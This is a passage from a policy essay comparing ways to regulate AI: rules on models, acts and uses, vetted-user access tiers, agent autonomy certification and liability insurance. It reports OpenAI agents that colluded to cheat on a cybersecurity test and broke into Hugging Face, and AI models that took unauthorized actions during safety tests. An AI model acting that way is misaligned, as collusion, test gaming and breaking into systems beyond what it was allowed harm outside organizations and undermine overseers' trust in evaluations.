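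A model-based rule can require tests before a developer publishes an open-weight model, but afterward nobody can recall the copies, and users can train the safeguards out of them. The voluntary review that the White House agreed with leading AI companies in August 2026 seems to leave out open-weight models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). A use-case rule could cover a model offered as a medical assistant, but its publisher could avoid the rule by calling it a general-purpose model.

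The fourth case actually happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity test cooperated to cheat on it and broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, investigated the incident, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their report.

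The law already has a clear act-based rule that nobody may enter another company's computers without permission, whatever tool they use. The victim has a strong reason to look for a breach, and the rule will apply equally to future models. But American computer crime law generally requires intent, and a developer can say that it never intended the break-in. The ban also takes effect only after someone has gotten in. A model-based rule could require the developer to isolate its tests, watch its agents and report escapes. Use-case rules mostly apply once a company sells a system or puts it to use, and Europe's AI Act generally excludes earlier research and testing.

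A model-based rule depends heavily on developers to report their own failures. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log these failures and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. Outside testers catch some failures that developers don't report. Nolan reports that Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its tests of two models in July 2026. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards.

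Suppose, finally, that a developer never releases its best model but uses it to design the next one. A use-case rule has little to apply to because the developer sells nothing. An act-based rule has no reserved act to apply to because no profession has an exclusive right to write software or run experiments. A legislature could create one, for example by forbidding AI to start a large training run without a named person's approval. But only the developer's staff would know about a breach, and here too the developer could satisfy the rule by having someone sign without careful review.

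A model-based rule can cover this case if it applies from training onward. The White House's framework would partly do this by restricting use before launch. During the government's review of up to 30 days, the developer's own employees would have limited access to the model, and the company would have to keep detailed logs of who used it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But officials asked for models that are nearly ready to launch, so a model the company never plans to launch might never be reviewed.

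### Restricting the model and vetting the user

Pharmacy laws keep a dangerous product behind a counter and let approved people have it. Anthropic and OpenAI now restrict help with cybersecurity and biology in a similar way. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that limit its help in risky areas, and only vetted users can get Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Likewise, anyone can buy low-dose ibuprofen, but stronger tablets need a prescription.

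The reason for vetting users is that the same request can be harmless or criminal. A hospital's security team and a gang trying to extort the hospital may both ask how to exploit a flaw in its software, and a filter that checks only the question can't distinguish them. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that screening a model's output will also miss new biological threats, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological design will do. They propose that research institutions vouch for their scientists, much as banks must check who their customers are.

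Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had three tiers as of October 2026.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests and writing code that exploits flaws | Organizations | Up to 75 |
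| Specialized Access | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 |

These tiers work much like scopes of practice. Every tier forbids some acts, such as extortion and physical damage. An individual who wants Defense Access must show government identification and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access and lacks recognized credentials must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with security certifications, and show recent work. It must also attest to controls such as background checks and phishing-resistant logins. Anyone with access at any tier needs separate approval before using it to serve customers.

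Anthropic decides who gets access, although it reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the U.S. government. It aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks. A rejected applicant may reapply after seven days. If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion."

OpenAI's terms are similar. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, may not resell their access, and can't get the most specialized model just by signing a contract. Since September 2026, individual members have had to log in with a physical security key, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

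For biology, OpenAI accepts organizations whose research purpose fits their institution's mission. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires them to report suspected misuse within 24 hours and to cover third-party claims if someone violates the terms using their access. OpenAI, too, may suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund. A university takes on some of the risk for its researchers, which gives it a reason to supervise them.

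Another approach gives users a model's results without direct access to it, much as a clinic gives a patient one injection instead of the bottle. In August 2026 Anthropic began running its security scanning product on Mythos 5. Customers submit their own code and get a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but can't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access.

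### Who controls the gate

Organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to an early version of Mythos, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as a new center of power in the security industry. A security firm with access to the restricted model may find flaws that its rivals miss. Anthropic also sells its own security product, so it helps decide which potential competitors get its best tool. North Carolina's dentists had a similar conflict of interest when they decided who could whiten teeth. The comparison is imperfect, because a single company is generally free to choose its customers, and no evidence suggests that Anthropic has favored its own product.

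*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, accepts that there are good reasons for tiers but criticizes companies for devising them separately, without shared standards, published criteria or a clear way to appeal. It also warns that people outside the United States can lose access overnight. Anthropic's October 2026 terms partly address this criticism, because applicants can now read what evidence they need, but they still have no outside body to appeal to.

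One mistaken refusal shows why that matters. In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher says he or she passed the identity check but was told the account was ineligible. Support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. Anthropic had approved the same researcher instantly. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens. Frank Dent, whose diploma West Virginia's board rejected, could at least take an examination or go to court.

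The government has also begun controlling who can use AI models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut out every customer to comply. Fortune (2026) reports that global access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert, said that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the order (Winnipeg Free Press, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026).

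OpenAI then agreed to limit its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the administration had approved, but said such a process should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). By July the government was deciding who could join both companies' restricted programs, according to anonymous sources cited in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin 2026). The White House called participation voluntary.

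*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the program is voluntary in name only, because companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. The center doesn't object to restricting a dangerous model, but it wants Congress to write the rules, with public disclosure and a right to go to court. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute has also called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime, so the criticism does not come only from the president's political opponents.

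A published government standard would at least let companies know what they have to prove. According to Nolan, the August framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models with the government's approval. State licensing boards have often favored existing practitioners, but they have usually had to publish their entry requirements.

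Restricting access also works only while the capability stays rare. A group got into an early version of Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, and Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months, according to Just Security. Pharmacy laws stay effective longer because a patient can't copy a tablet. Restricting an AI model may give defenders only a few months to repair their software, though those months could be valuable.

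### Certifying how far an agent may act alone

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, proposes certifying agents by how much they involve their users. It describes five levels, from least to most autonomous, in which the user is respectively an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An agent at the fourth level asks the user to approve important actions or to help when it gets stuck. At the fifth level, the user can only watch the agent and switch it off in an emergency.

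The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case," a set of arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. An outside body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute or METR, would then test it. In one proposed test, the agent first attempts a task without help. If it does well enough, it counts as fully autonomous. If not, the testers repeat the task with increasing help until it succeeds, and the amount of help it needed determines its level. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent were given a new tool or working environment, perhaps through a quicker review if the change was small.

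The certificate would record the highest level at which an agent may operate. The essay presents it mainly as information for developers, auditors and other agents. It would become a license only if the law prohibited running an agent without a certificate or above its certified level.

The renewal requirement is an advantage over a permission that continues after the software has changed. But autonomy alone is a poor measure of danger, because an agent that sorts holiday photographs unsupervised is safer than one that sets insulin doses with a tired nurse's approval. A regulator would need to consider both the level of autonomy and what the agent does, as the Cicero Institute's bill begins to do for clinical services. The essay also raises the question of how to keep approval from becoming "meaningless rubber stamping." Certification also describes an agent's behavior only in the conditions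 its developer and the testers foresaw, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not supposed to work together.

Autonomy levels could also help courts decide who pays for harm. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* proposes a scale for this, modeled on Britain's law on self-driving cars, which makes an authorized company responsible while the car drives itself. The European think tank interface draws on the same law. The maker of an agent that acts alone would bear more of the blame. A user who approved each step would keep some of it, which is fair only if they understood what they were approving.

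### Paying for harm instead of asking permission

A state could also let anyone offer an AI service and make the provider pay for the harm it causes. The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) sets out when this works. Lawsuits have the advantage over regulation when a company understands its risks better than a regulator does, but regulation has the advantage when the company couldn't pay for the harm or victims are unlikely to sue.

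By these tests, liability suits the prescription case fairly well, because an injured patient can often identify the company and prove what it approved. It also suits the break-in, since Hugging Face knows it was attacked and OpenAI has the money to pay damages. It works badly for the tenant, who may never learn of the mistake, and worse for the man with the open-weight model, who may have nobody to sue. Liability may also come too late for a model that its developer uses only internally, since the model may harm nobody until it causes a disaster.

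A company may have no financial reason to prevent a disaster that would cause more damage than it could pay for. Suppose a company worth $50 million runs a system that has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company can lose at most $50 million, so its own expected loss is $50,000 a year. A precaution that costs $1 million a year and halves the risk would save the public $5 million a year but the company only $25,000, so the company would lose money by taking it.

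Compulsory insurance could correct this. If the company had to insure against the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be about $10 million a year. The precaution would cut the premium by $5 million, so the company would pay $1 million for it. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the system, and no official would have to approve it first.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues for using insurance to govern frontier AI. It contends that other market-based proposals needlessly duplicate insurance, which is already a mature industry that governments know how to regulate. It does not compare insurance with licensing in depth. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) considers insurance as a way to expand access to legal help.

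The premium reflects the danger only if the insurer can estimate it. Car insurers have millions of accidents to learn from, while AI disasters are rare and next year's model may fail in new ways. Josephine Wolff's *Cyberinsurance Policy* (2022) describes how insurers struggled to work out which security measures reduced losses from computer attacks, even after years of selling coverage. An insurer might also refuse to cover $10 billion at any price, and the insurance requirement would then work as a ban.

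In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil suggests that courts act before a disaster by awarding extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. The developer would then pay for the risk it took as well as the damage it did. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify, but a jury would have to decide how close the agents came to causing something much worse, and experts disagree widely about such risks.

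### Using one kind of rule or several

The best argument for act-based rules is that prescribing a drug or filing a lawsuit remains the same act when the technology changes. A legislature can allow AI to perform one narrow act at a time and withdraw permission if patients get hurt. Officials need to know only whether someone performed the act and what happened afterward, not how a model works. The main argument against these rules is that they cover only dangers that legislators have recognized and can describe. Professions also helped write many of the existing lists of restricted acts, so applying all of them to AI could protect professionals' incomes more than patients.

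Model-based rules are best suited to dangers nobody has listed. A few companies train the most capable models, and a regulator can require precautions while a dangerous system is still in one place. The rules are weakest where the danger depends on the user. A model can pass every test its developer runs and still harm a patient if a clinic never enters the patient's allergies. These rules also give great power to whoever decides which models are too dangerous, as the events of June 2026 showed.

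Résumé screening is a stronger argument for use-case rules than any of the five cases above. No license protects the applicant, who usually can't see how the software works, and a rule can make the seller correct a bias for every employer at once. But as people do more work with general-purpose models, a regulator can learn less from the seller's intended use.

Governments already combine these approaches for drugs. The FDA approves the product, a state licenses the prescriber, and a pharmacist checks the prescription. For AI renewals, the model's developer could be responsible for securing it, the company that sells the service could have to prove that it works, and the state could authorize the act itself. Each would handle the part it can check, since the developer doesn't know which patients a clinic treats and a medical board has no practical way to inspect a training run.

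Combining the three kinds of rule adds paperwork and could also leave safety checks undone. At the Hyatt Regency, several companies handled the drawings, and each could assume that another had checked the joints. Three sets of rules for one AI system could have the same effect unless the law specifies who must check what. Small companies would also find it harder than large ones to satisfy three regulators.

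Combining the rules also doesn't help much where all of them are weak. The tenant's chatbot and the man's open-weight model would remain lightly regulated even if a state adopted all three, because the harm comes from private conversations that no official or pharmacist sees. A ban could reach those conversations only if someone monitored them. For these users, a tested public service, like the chatbot Alaska's courts helped build, may do more good than another prohibition.
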